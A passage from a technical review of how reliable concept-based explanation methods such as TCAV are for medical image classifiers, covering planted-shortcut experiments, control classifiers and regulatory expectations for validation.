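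| Layer | SignalCAV, ISIC | Support vector machine, ISIC | SignalCAV, ImageNet | Support vector machine, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 4.0 | 0.989 | 0.756 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 3.5 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 3.4 | 0.885 | 0.708 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

At layer 4.1, SignalCAV raises agreement on ISIC skin images from 0.735 to 0.998 and lowers it on ImageNet from 0.932 to 0.662. A method can therefore increase agreement between layers on one kind of image and reduce it on another. Averaged over all fifteen combinations of network and layer, agreement with SignalCAV is 0.90 on ISIC and 0.74 on ImageNet. With support vector machines, it is 0.77 on ISIC and 0.80 on ImageNet. These results do not support a general claim that layers conflict more often on clinical images.

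Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of means gives a poorer CAV on ImageNet because the classification problem is more complex. That may be right, but the near-perfect agreement on skin images could also come from a flaw in the negative set. This set pools Derm7pt images with the label "absent", much like the set that made opposite signs look alike in the melanoma re-analysis. If the CAVs share this flaw at every layer, they could agree even if they are wrong.

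### Why clinical concepts are harder

**Findings that occur together.** Irregular signs tend to occur together and in melanomas, so their CAVs can become entangled, and the similarities among these CAVs suggest that they do. This cause has the best support of the four discussed here, but nobody has measured how much of a clinical score it accounts for. Probe sets balanced by diagnosis would help measure this.

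**Small or graded signs.** In the re-analysis, the clinical CAVs were less accurate than the confounder CAVs, as Yan and colleagues had found on their own images. Nicolson and colleagues think the confounders are easier because they are visually simpler, but they did not check this hypothesis by varying the size or severity of a sign.

Small signs are likely to be difficult for a statistical reason: they occupy few positions in a layer's grid. The last stage of a ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid. A striped texture can fill all 49 positions, while a few irregular dots might occupy two. Suppose a concept shifts each activation at the positions it occupies by 0.2 standard deviations, all activations have equal, independent noise, and each probe set has 70 images. The difference-of-means CAV for the texture then has a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the true direction. For the dots, the similarity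 is about 0.23, and reaching 0.76 would take roughly 1,700 images in each set. Real activations are correlated, so these figures only illustrate the size of the problem.

Graded signs are also difficult because borderline cases can end up in either probe set. Regression concept vectors would avoid this, but they require a measurement of the sign, and none is readily available for the irregularity of a pigment network.

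Expert labels are scarce because labelling a sign such as an atypical pigment network takes a specialist, whereas anyone can recognise a ruler. Small probe sets cannot fully explain the lower accuracy of the CAVs for clinical signs, though, because the ruler CAVs were much more accurate with the same number of images. A shortage of labels matters most when the sign is also faint or small.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one network, which recognised 365 kinds of scene, with two sets of labelled probe photographs. One set had 19,733 images from ADE20k and the other had 10,103 from Pascal. They compared the concept activation vectors (CAVs) from the two sets for 32 concepts that appeared in more than 1% of the combined images.

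The CAVs separated the images well, with a mean AUC above 85% in both collections, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock", the CAVs had AUCs of 93% and 83% on their own collections, but their cosine similarity was slightly negative, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

Some of that difference could be noise, since even repeated CAVs for the same skin sign reach a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4. But other methods were affected too. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used a method that assigns a concept to each neuron, 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels from the two collections. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. In a third method, which predicts the network's output from the concepts present, "dog" became important for the class "corn field" when the images came from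 Pascal. The researchers suspect that the collections' different contents explain these results. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. Melanoma audits that combine ISIC with Derm7pt don't follow this advice, but both datasets contain dermoscopic photographs, so the mismatch may be smaller than the one between Pascal and a collection of scenes. Their evidence comes from everyday scenes, and the melanoma study didn't compare probe sets from different clinics. It is therefore plausible, but not yet demonstrated, that taking probe images from a different source causes failures in skin images.

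### Concepts that are harder to learn than the diagnosis

Ramaswamy and colleagues raise another objection, which applies directly to the low clinical accuracies. An explanation such as "the network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and shower" assumes that the network can recognise toilets and showers. The researchers tested this assumption by training linear classifiers on the features of a ResNet-18 and scoring them with normalised average precision, which allows comparisons between common and rare categories.

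The median learnability score was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used probe collection and 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. In a collection of bird images, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. All five concepts that best explained "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The paper argues that a concept must be easy to learn to be a correct explanation, though this alone does not make it correct.

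The melanoma classifier seems to be in a similar position. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.91 corresponds to about 83% accuracy on a balanced set. The clinical signs could be read from its activations with 60–75% accuracy at best, so it is hard to see how the network could base its diagnosis mainly on them.

This comparison puts the signs at a slight disadvantage. The network learned melanoma from thousands of photographs, whereas each CAV was trained on 70, and a layer may encode a sign in a form that a linear classifier misses. More labelled images could narrow the gap. Until then, a high TCAV score for an atypical pigment network is weak evidence that the classifier uses that sign. The problem also affects everyday photographs. Stripes give clean results because they are unusually easy to learn, and many everyday objects would give much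 worse ones.

### A planted bias in chest X-rays

Expert labels are scarce, so Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, create CAVs from written descriptions instead of labelled concept images. They use a vision-language model, which places images and text in a shared space so that an X-ray lies near a sentence that describes it.

The method trains two linear maps. One, $h$, converts the features of the vision-language model into those of the network under study, and the other converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion of image features. It also rewards text and image features that return to their starting point after a round trip. The CAV for a sentence $c$ is then

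$$v_c=h(\Psi(c)),$$

where $\Psi(c)$ is the sentence's position in the shared space. Once $h$ exists, testing a new concept takes only a new sentence.

All the experiments use the penultimate layer. TextCAVs ranks sentences by the size of the concept sensitivity instead of counting positive signs, so scores of only 0 or 1 are not a problem at this layer. But the study does not test whether the ranking would change at another layer.

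The clinical test used MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Nicolson, Gal and Noble trained a ResNet-50 on 368,945 images to recognise four conditions and the absence of findings. For concepts, they used 5,000 sentences drawn at random from the reports. BiomedCLIP, a model for medical images and text, provided the shared space.

They then deliberately biased the training data by removing every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a breathing tube or a pacemaker. All the remaining patients with atelectasis had a device, so a second network could learn to detect devices instead of the disease. This shortcut was likely because devices were easier to detect. A separate classifier detected them with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for atelectasis in the standard network.

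For each class, the researchers read the 50 top-ranked sentences and counted how many related to that class:

| Class | Related sentences, standard network | Related sentences, biased network |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 74% | 76% |
| Atelectasis | 56% | 4% |
| Enlarged heart | 94% | 90% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 90% | 80% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 100% |

Only the class with the planted bias showed a large change. Among its top 50 sentences, the number that mentioned support devices rose from 13 to 44. The top five were all about devices, for example, the position of a feeding tube.

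The fault that the concept method found was much less visible in ordinary performance figures. On the standard test images, the average AUC over the five classes fell only from 0.83 to 0.81, and the AUC for atelectasis from 0.73 to 0.68. On test images with the same bias as the training data, the AUC for atelectasis was 0.81, so a hospital whose patients followed that pattern would have seen an apparent improvement. The same method had also identified all four secret trojans (deliberately planted faults) in a competition on ImageNet networks.

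This is the best evidence that concept methods can work on clinical images, partly because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. But it is narrower than it first appears, because a support device is a distinct object that the model can detect easily, more like a ruler than an irregular pigment network. The high percentages for the other classes are also weak evidence about clinical signs, since many of the related sentences restate the diagnosis. For example, one of the top sentences for an enlarged heart is "Heart size continues to be mildly enlarged."

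The planted bias was also as strong as possible, with a device in every case of atelectasis. The standard network already had 13 sentences about devices in its top 50, and the study provides no way to determine whether that network also uses devices, the conversion from text was inaccurate, or the gradient was noisy. The increase to 44 in the biased network is convincing because the standard network provides a comparison. An auditor of a hospital's existing system would have only one count, and a count of 13 could mean a mild shortcut or none at all.

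## Tests on classifiers whose training target is known

The chest X-ray test was convincing because Nicolson, Gal and Noble chose what the biased network would learn. With an ordinary clinical network, nobody knows what the prediction depends on, so a surprising concept score may come from a fault in the network or the method. A known training target removes much of the ambiguity. If researchers train a classifier to detect irregular pigmentation and a concept method ranks streaks first, they have good reason to suspect the method.

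Such a classifier is a positive control. It tests whether a method finds a concept that the network learned, but not whether the method also reports concepts that the network did not learn. A method that reported "pigmentation" for every network would pass every pigmentation control. To detect this error, researchers need a negative control, which is a classifier trained on photographs with randomly shuffled diagnoses.

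### Randomised networks

The logic of these tests comes from work on saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compares the explanations before and after. For the function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so an explanation based on the gradient changes when the weights do. A second test compares the network's explanations with those for a network trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such a map could outline a lesion even if the network had learned nothing about lesions.

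These tests can also be confounded. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. In its tasks, each image contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and a separate network learned to classify each one. An accurate map therefore had to highlight different objects for different networks. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

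TCAV's usual significance test randomises the concept images but not the network. A concept can pass this test even if the network learned nothing useful, because a network trained on shuffled labels still has gradients, and those gradients have a sign along the CAV.

### Planted signals in medical images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the images of one group. To test whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had placed in other groups. They counted the network as reliant if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the group with the planted signal. For a normal network, the figure had to stay below 10% for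 every signal and group. This check is stronger than knowing the training labels, because it measures how the network responds to the signal.

The TCAV concepts were the planted signals and six regions of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but had difficulty detecting the blur. Scores for the anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between a network that relied on a planted signal and a normal one. This is weak evidence that the scores were identical, but an auditor who tested only those concepts would have had no warning of the problem. An auditor who tests only the seven checklist structures could miss a ruler in the same way.

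TCAV raised few false alarms in these tests, and it helped people who already suspected that a classifier relied on a planted signal. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without an explanation. With TCAV, it was 3 among people who did not know about possible signals and 2 among those who did. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more hopeful view of detecting unknown signals and proposes a common measure for comparing how well explanation methods detect them.

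Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, added a date or a National Health Service logo to 40 photographs of the retina, without training a classifier on these artefacts, and checked whether the explanation still pointed to the same evidence. They compared the explanations before and after the change using the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap between the two by everything that appears in either. They explained two models that identify lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. For the model that outlines structures, the index was 0.96 to 0.98 for the optic disc with the date added, but only 0.25 to 0.43 for vessels with the logo added.

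High overlap is desirable here only if the model ignores the artefact. If a disease classifier had learned to use the logo, an accurate explanation would have to change when the logo appeared, and the index would count that change as instability. Without a known target, the test measures robustness, and Mollapour and colleagues say that it provides no causal proof.

### An audit that edits dermoscopic photographs

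Tags and logos are easy to add to an image, but a pigment network is part of the lesion, so Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the dermoscopic structures themselves. They then tested whether TCAV and a *counterfactual audit*, which changes an image and records the classifier's response, could recover each classifier's target.

Their image generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, with one input for each checklist structure. They trained it on ISIC 2020, a collection of 33,126 photographs without expert labels for these structures, so they used labels estimated by a separate concept model trained on Derm7pt. To test one concept, they raise its input from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six inputs, the starting noise and the target colour fixed. They measure the concept's effect as the average change in the classifier's logit.

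The result could depend on the starting lesion, so the researchers used four sets of starting values. Two came from real benign lesions and melanomas, with 64 image sequences per knob. The other two were artificial prototypes of each diagnosis, which produced less realistic images.

A second concept model, which had not supplied the diffusion model's labels, was used to test the knobs. For pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures, the concept's own knob raised its reading more than any other knob did. A knob can pass this test and still raise another concept more than its own. The pigmentation knob, for example, raised the reading for blue-whitish veil by 7.2 standard deviations and the reading for pigmentation by only 3.2.

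### Why the first controls were confounded

For the first positive controls, Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the quarter of training photographs with the highest estimated label for a concept, either pigmentation or blue-whitish veil, from the quarter with the lowest. They had written a pass rule into the code beforehand. Each control's target had to have the largest positive and significant effect for at least three of the four sets of starting values. For a classifier trained on shuffled melanoma labels, the largest effect had to be below 0.25 times the median for real melanoma classifiers.

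The pigmentation control passed for all four sets, but the veil control failed for all four. By its own rule, the audit was invalid.

Much of the failure comes from the labels. Only 41 of the 33,126 photographs had an estimated veil label of 0.5 or more, and the median was 0.0004, so most photographs in the "high" quarter had almost no sign of a veil. The two quarters differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and −1.12 in pigment network. A classifier could therefore separate them best by looking for vessels and a missing pigment network. The classifier responded this way in the audit, where the vascular and pigmentation knobs each raised the logit by 4.9 and the veil knob by 1.2.

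TCAV passed the same veil control in six of eight settings, which was enough under its rule. This pass was circular because Rahman and colleagues had chosen the veil images for the CAV with the same estimated labels used to train the control classifier. If "high veil" mostly meant more vessels, the CAV and the classifier would both encode vessels, and TCAV would produce a match under the label "veil".

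Confounding may not fully explain the audit's failure. The veil knob was one of the three that did not work properly, so even a classifier that truly detected veils might have failed. The later controls do not resolve this because they cover only the four concepts with working knobs.

### Matched controls

In the second design, Rahman and colleagues paired each photograph that had a high label for the target concept with one that had a low label, the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six concepts. The pairs differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target and by at most 0.158 in any other concept. Because the diagnoses match, a classifier trained on these pairs can't succeed by detecting melanoma, the likely flaw in many of the clinical CAVs.

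The tests used three ResNet-50s and one vision transformer for each of the four concepts. The audit identified the training target of all 16 classifiers. Thirteen passed for all four sets of starting values, and three regression controls passed for three of the four.

The four controls for each concept were trained on the same pairs, so the sixteen successes are closer to four as evidence. The audit and the controls also shared a source of labels, and an error in those labels could have made them agree. To reduce this risk, the researchers built new controls with labels from the second concept model. All 12 passed, but they covered only three of the four concepts, because regression yielded only 37 training pairs, below the minimum of 50. Both concept models had learned from the same Derm7pt photographs, so they could still share some errors.

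The researchers designed the matched controls after the first controls had failed. They fixed the rules in code before each run that tested them, which limits their ability to choose a favourable result, but no outside registry recorded those rules. Knowing what a classifier was trained to detect also doesn't show how it detects it. For example, a classifier trained to detect vessels may rely on the redness that usually accompanies them.

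### How TCAV did on the same classifiers

A control passed under TCAV only if its target concept had the highest mean score of the seven concepts and differed significantly from random CAVs in at least six of eight settings. The settings combined two layers, two ways of choosing concept images and two groups of photographs to score. Under the researchers' own version of TCAV, 11 of the 16 matched controls passed.

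TCAV failed to recover the target in all four vision transformers and in one ResNet-50 trained on pigmentation. It recovered 11 of 12 targets in the ResNet-50s, so the positive controls support TCAV fairly well for that architecture.

The transformer failures may come from this version of TCAV rather than from the method in general. A transformer represents an image as a set of vectors called tokens. Rahman and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens before training the CAV, and summed the gradient over them. But in the standard version of this transformer, only one token, the class token, affects the output after the last block. The averaged activation mostly reflects the 196 tokens for image patches, which no longer affect the output at that point. If this mismatch spoiled all four settings at the last block, a control could pass at most four of eight settings and would fail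 regardless of the results at the middle layer. Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Captum, a widely used software library, includes its own implementation of TCAV. With default settings, it recovered none of the three matched controls it was given. This result is weak evidence about the software itself, because the researchers ran it only at the last of the two layers, where 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. Its failure rate is also hard to compare with the others, because it was given three controls instead of 16.

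A simpler method did as well as the audit. Rahman and colleagues used the second model's concept scores and the average colour of real test photographs to predict each classifier's logit. The target had the largest coefficient in all 16 matched controls. However, matching makes this test easy because it removes most of the correlation between the target and other concepts, which is what usually misleads a method based on association.

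### The shuffled-label classifier

The negative-control ratio is the largest concept effect in the shuffled-label classifier divided by the median of the largest effects in the melanoma classifiers. For TCAV, an effect is the mean score minus the null score. The ratio was 0.65 at the middle layers and 0.90 at the last layers, far above the limit of 0.25. At the last layers, the shuffled-label classifier appeared to respond to its strongest concept almost as much as a typical melanoma classifier did to its own.

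TCAV makes such a result likely because it discards the size of each sensitivity. Suppose the CAV at the last layer is $v=(1,0)$. A melanoma classifier has final weights $(2,\ 1)$, and a shuffled-label classifier has weights $(0.02,\ -0.05)$. Their concept sensitivities are 2 and 0.02, but both TCAV scores are 1. With a null score of 0.5, both effects are 0.5, so the ratio of the shuffled-label effect to the melanoma effect is 1. If the effects were measured in logits, the ratio would be 0.01.

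The single negative control does not show that the counterfactual audit passes and TCAV fails. The audit's logit ratio was only 0.023, but the shuffled-label classifier's logits hardly varied. Their standard deviation on real photographs was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. When the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the standard deviation of its logits, the audit's ratio rose to 0.47. This also exceeds the limit, although they chose the limit for logits and made the adjustment only after seeing the results.

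Rahman and colleagues later trained 17 more shuffled-label classifiers, bringing the total to 18. Eleven of the 18 would have met the original condition, so the first verdict depended partly on which classifier they trained. The new classifiers also revealed weaknesses in the audit. Its significance test reported a positive effect in 13% of combinations of classifier, knob and starting values, and its rule for positive controls would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation detectors. The networks started with weights trained on everyday photographs, so they may have responded to darkness or colour before they were trained on skin lesions.

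A stricter measure, the margin, worked better. It is the effect of the target knob minus the largest effect of any other knob, divided by the spread of the logits. All the matched controls for pigment network and vascular structures, and seven of eight for pigmentation, had larger margins than any shuffled-label classifier. The regression controls had margins near zero, so their passes are weak evidence. The researchers devised this measure after seeing the results. They never ran TCAV on the 17 extra classifiers, so it might look better or worse against 18 networks than it did against one.

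### Retraining and disagreement between methods

An explanation that changes when someone retrains a network can still be correct, because the second network may have learned something different. It is more suspicious if another method finds little change in the same networks. Rahman and colleagues compared the pattern of concept effects between classifiers of the same architecture with different random seeds, using a rank correlation:

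| Method | Matched controls recovered | Negative-control ratio, adjusted for output scale | Correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.47 | 0.883 |
| TCAV, researchers' version | 11 of 16 | 0.834 | 0.318 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.889 | 0.209 |
| Regression on concept scores | 16 of 16 | 0.45 | 0.976 |

The TCAV ratio of 0.834 covers both layers. The audit's patterns were similar from seed to seed, so TCAV's low correlation of 0.318 suggests that its scores vary more than the networks' behaviour does. Someone auditing melanoma classifiers could therefore reach different conclusions about two trained classifiers, even if both diagnosed equally well.

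A study of heart recordings found similar instability, but without a known target. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained a network five times to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and tested three concepts at three layers. The direction of influence reversed significantly in four of the nine concept-layer combinations in at least one retrained network. They count three combinations as replicated, but one was not significant in their reference network, so their stated rule leaves only two. The study shows that reversals can happen, but one architecture and five training runs are too few to give a reliable rate.

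Stable results are not necessarily correct either. Regression on concept scores had the most stable results in the table, yet it disagreed with the audit about the melanoma classifiers. Vascular structures had the largest concept coefficient in all six main ISIC classifiers, but raising the vascular knob increased the classifiers' logit by only 0.29 on average. An analysis devised after the main results suggests that the increase in vascular structures raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, while the knob also weakened other concepts, which lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77. In this case, the regression coefficients indicated a response to vascular structures that the imperfect intervention had partly hidden.

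The audit's finding about pigmentation is firmer. Raising the pigmentation knob increased the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average, and in all six trained on another collection, HAM10000, by 4.01. After adjustment for output scale, the effect averaged 1.01 in the six main ISIC classifiers, compared with 0.23 in the shuffled-label classifiers. Part of the effect is due to colour, because the knob also changes the image's average colour. The generated images are only 128 pixels wide, and the melanoma classifiers separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions poorly, with AUCs of 0.629 to 0.677. The regression effect was positive in the ISIC classifiers but did not replicate consistently on HAM10000.

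### The conflict over late layers

Aslam and colleagues recommend using the penultimate layer as a substitute for the layers just before it, and the supplement to *Overlooked Factors* describes TCAV on features from the penultimate layer. Nicolson and colleagues avoid that layer because every run on it gives a score of 0 or 1. The melanoma controls test this disagreement directly. In a ResNet-50, averaging the last block's activations over positions gives the penultimate activations. The last-layer runs by Rahman and colleagues therefore resemble E-TCAV, except that they use logistic regression instead of the difference of means.

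The positive controls offer some support for TCAV at the penultimate layer. Each control had four settings per layer and needed six passes to succeed, so at least two passes had to come from the penultimate layer. TCAV therefore found the target in at least half of the settings at that layer in each of the 11 successful ResNet-50s. But the TCAV score alone may not have identified the target, because several concepts can score 1 at that layer, and the researchers broke ties by comparing the angle between each CAV and the gradient. They do not report how often the angle decided the result in the matched controls.

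The negative control is the stronger evidence against relying on scores from this layer. A ratio of 0.90 is close to the value expected under affine degeneracy. Rahman and colleagues suggest that pattern-based CAVs may behave differently. These CAVs were better aligned in the tests by Pahde and colleagues, so they might be better at ranking the right concept first, but they would not restore the discarded magnitude.

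These findings are compatible with the agreement that Aslam and colleagues measured, because several layers can give the same result for a concept that the network barely uses. Moving to a middle layer only partly solves the problem, because the ratio of 0.65 there was still more than twice the limit, and the auditor would again have to choose among layers that may give conflicting results.

The penultimate layer is more useful if the analyst keeps the size of the response, as TextCAVs does. A melanoma auditor could take the dot product of each unit-length CAV with the final weights and divide it by the spread of the classifier's logits. The auditor could then compare the result with the same measure for several classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Neither Aslam and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues has run this test with difference-of-means CAVs, so it is unknown whether E-TCAV would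 recover the targets of the matched controls.

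## Concept scores as validation evidence for medical imaging systems

Control experiments test an explanation method, but a developer who wants to bring a melanoma classifier into clinics needs evidence about the classifier itself. The evidence required depends on the claim, which might be that the classifier is accurate, that it will stay accurate in a new hospital, that it is unaffected by rulers in the images, or that it uses the same signs as a dermatologist.

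| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a concept score can add |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity on independent patients with a confirmed diagnosis | Nothing direct |
| Performance in a new hospital | The same measures on patients from other hospitals | Ideas about which differences between hospitals to test |
| No reliance on a named shortcut | Photographs that differ only in the shortcut, with a limit on how much the output may change | A warning if the score is high, but little reassurance otherwise |
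| Agreement with clinical reasoning | Expert labels for the clinical signs, and tests of whether the output responds to them | Relevant but weak evidence about that response |

A concept score does not directly measure accuracy. If the developer lowers the classifier's probability threshold for reporting melanoma from 50% to 10%, the classifier catches more melanomas and raises more false alarms, but its gradients and TCAV scores stay the same.

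A shortcut can make accuracy depend on the hospital. Suppose a classifier clears 95% of harmless moles when the photograph has no ruler and 60% when it has one. Its specificity is 91.5% in a hospital that uses rulers for 10% of harmless moles, and 70.5% in a hospital that uses them for 70%. A high concept score for rulers might prompt the developer to compare two such hospitals, but the developer would need photographs from both to measure the drop.

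### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what developers should submit for devices that contain AI. The guidance is not binding, and in July 2026 the FDA's website still labelled it a draft and "not for implementation".

AI researchers often use "validation" for the stage at which they tune a model. The FDA uses it only for objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. By that definition, a CAV's accuracy on held-out probe images is a check on the explanation and does not validate the device.

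For a diagnostic device, the agency treats diagnostic accuracy as the key measure. Developers should specify the analysis before the study begins, give 95% confidence intervals, and compare the device with a clinician, another validated device or standard care on the same patients. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and the agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If doctors will use the device as an aid, the main test is usually a reader study, which compares their performance with and without it.

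The FDA uses a ruler in melanoma images as an example of a confounder. The agency warns that a model's reliance on such a cue is particularly hard to detect when the confounder appears in both the training and test data. It asks for separate results by hospital, equipment and other factors that could affect performance.

Explanations have a smaller role in the draft. The FDA accepts that they can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in it, but warns that poorly designed ones "could also significantly mislead users". It asks developers to validate explanation metrics and visualisations through "appropriate testing", but does not name a method or a pass mark. Elsewhere, it notes that devices resembling survey instruments may need evidence of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A concept score labelled "ruler" also raises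 the question of construct validity, although the FDA does not make that comparison.

In 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The agencies ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, as well as the logic behind its output when available.

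The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets separate requirements for transparency and accuracy. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Neither article prescribes a concept-based explanation method or a way to test one. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

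In its August 2026 recommendations, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a specialist group of researchers and pathologists finds that neither the FDA nor Europe's CE-marking system currently specifies what counts as sufficient evidence of explainability. Developers therefore have no regulatory standard that a TCAV score could meet.

### Whether explanations can replace performance testing

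Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods are unlikely to justify decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough internal and external validation as a more direct way to get what people hope for from explanations.

Many cancer specialists seem to agree with that order of priorities. The pathology group cites a consensus on AI-based biomarkers from 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology. They classed ground truth, performance and generalisability as essential, but explainability only as recommended. On this view, doctors can adopt a tool that works reproducibly in clinical trials even if nobody can explain its individual predictions.

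The pathology group thinks explainability contributes strongly to trust, especially in early adoption, high-stakes decisions and regulatory review, but does not consider it always necessary. Trust alone is a weak argument for explainability, because an explanation can increase trust whether or not the model deserves it.

Performance tests can miss a model's fault when the test images have the same bias as the training images. In the chest X-ray experiment, the network with the planted shortcut appeared to perform better than the standard one on test images with that bias. Adding images from a second hospital would not have exposed the fault if doctors there followed the same pattern. The developer could have used an explanation that pointed to support devices to decide which patients to add to the test.

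The objection about individual patients also applies less directly to TCAV, which describes a whole class of images. In their survey of brain-imaging research, Rahman and colleagues describe such global explanations as useful during development for checking whether a model has learned biases from its training data. This is a reasonable use of concept scores, but they can't substitute for accuracy on new patients. Ghassemi and colleagues are right that a plausible explanation can't make up for a missing performance study.

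### What the pathology recommendations add

The pathology group distinguishes *causal validity* from *causability*. An explanation has causal validity if changing the feature it identifies changes the model's prediction. It has causability if it fits established medical knowledge and helps a pathologist understand the result. A score for irregular streaks, a textbook feature, may have causability even if changing the streaks doesn't affect the prediction. An accurate report that a classifier relies on rulers has causal validity but little causability.

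After surveying more than 100 studies, the group concludes that researchers have mainly used explanations to visualise where a model looked. To verify how a model reasons, it asks for three kinds of evidence:

- **Causal evidence.** The prediction should change when someone alters the highlighted region. The alteration should look natural, for example by filling the region with neighbouring tissue, because a solid block is itself a strange object that could mislead the model.
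- **Concept evidence.** The model should respond to clinically defined features. The group recommends TCAV for this, with a comparison between the regions the model associates with a concept and those that experts mark.
- **Evidence from several sites.** Explanations should stay consistent across hospitals, scanners and staining methods.

Only a few studies have evaluated all three together. Obstacles include the cost of expert labels and disagreement among pathologists about those labels.

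The group would set requirements by risk. Pictures might be enough for a low-risk task such as pre-screening slides, while a moderate-risk task would need numerical tests of faithfulness, and a high-risk one would need several explanation methods and tests across sites. These levels are sensible but rest on the group's judgement, so it is unclear whether fewer faulty models would reach clinics.

It also recommends reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method and describing any disagreement between them. The group regards agreement between methods as stronger evidence, but that holds only if the methods don't share a flaw.

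### A shortcut without a significant TCAV score

A disagreement between methods led Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) to a probable shortcut in a classifier of digestive tract images. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, they trained a ResNet-152 to separate normal from abnormal endoscopy images. Its accuracy was 0.953 on held-out images and 0.880 on 100 images from other collections.

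The researchers tested two concepts, polyps and medical instruments. A polyp, a growth on the lining of the bowel, makes an image abnormal. An instrument can appear in normal or abnormal images and should not affect the diagnosis. For each concept, they trained CAVs on 20 pairs of positive and negative sets, with 45 images in each set. They balanced the sets so that instruments were equally common in the positive and negative images for polyps, and polyps were equally common in those for instruments.

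The TCAV score for polyps was 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class in every run. The instrument score was not significant, which Storås and colleagues considered medically unsurprising.

Concept relevance propagation, by contrast, showed that the channels associated with instruments contributed positively to the prediction "normal" in some normal images. To investigate, the researchers cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into images without instruments. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose from 0.949 to 0.967. Both changes are consistent with instruments pushing the prediction towards "normal".

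The pasted tube may also have hidden part of a polyp or left unnatural edges. Pasting a neutral patch of the same size in the same position would help show how much of the drop came from the instrument itself. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence about instruments than the non-significant score, because it measured how the predictions changed.

Storås and colleagues first say that the disagreement between the two methods concerns the normal class, but later say that it concerns only the abnormal class. They also used the largest CAV weights to select candidate channels for concept relevance propagation, so the methods were not fully independent.

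TCAV's result may partly reflect the choice of layer. The researchers examined only the last convolutional layer. In a standard ResNet-152, the logit is an affine function of that layer's output, so its gradient is the same for every image and each run's score for the logit would be either 0 or 1. The uniform polyp scores fit this pattern.

Five gastroenterologists, all experienced in endoscopy and familiar with machine learning, then answered a questionnaire about the explanations. Three had a positive impression of the TCAV scores and two had a negative one. One thought the scores could help show whether the model used the right patterns, while another found they contained too little information. The scores seemed to match what the doctors expected but gave no warning about instruments.

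The doctors disagreed about which method they preferred. One chose ordinary heat maps and another wanted no explanations during procedures. One doctor also pointed out that a heat map could reduce trust in a correct model by highlighting a different area from the one a doctor would examine. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not ready for clinical use but can help developers. A questionnaire with five respondents can't show whether explanations improve diagnosis, and the study did not measure the doctors' accuracy with and without them.

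### Why a non-significant score does not rule out a shortcut

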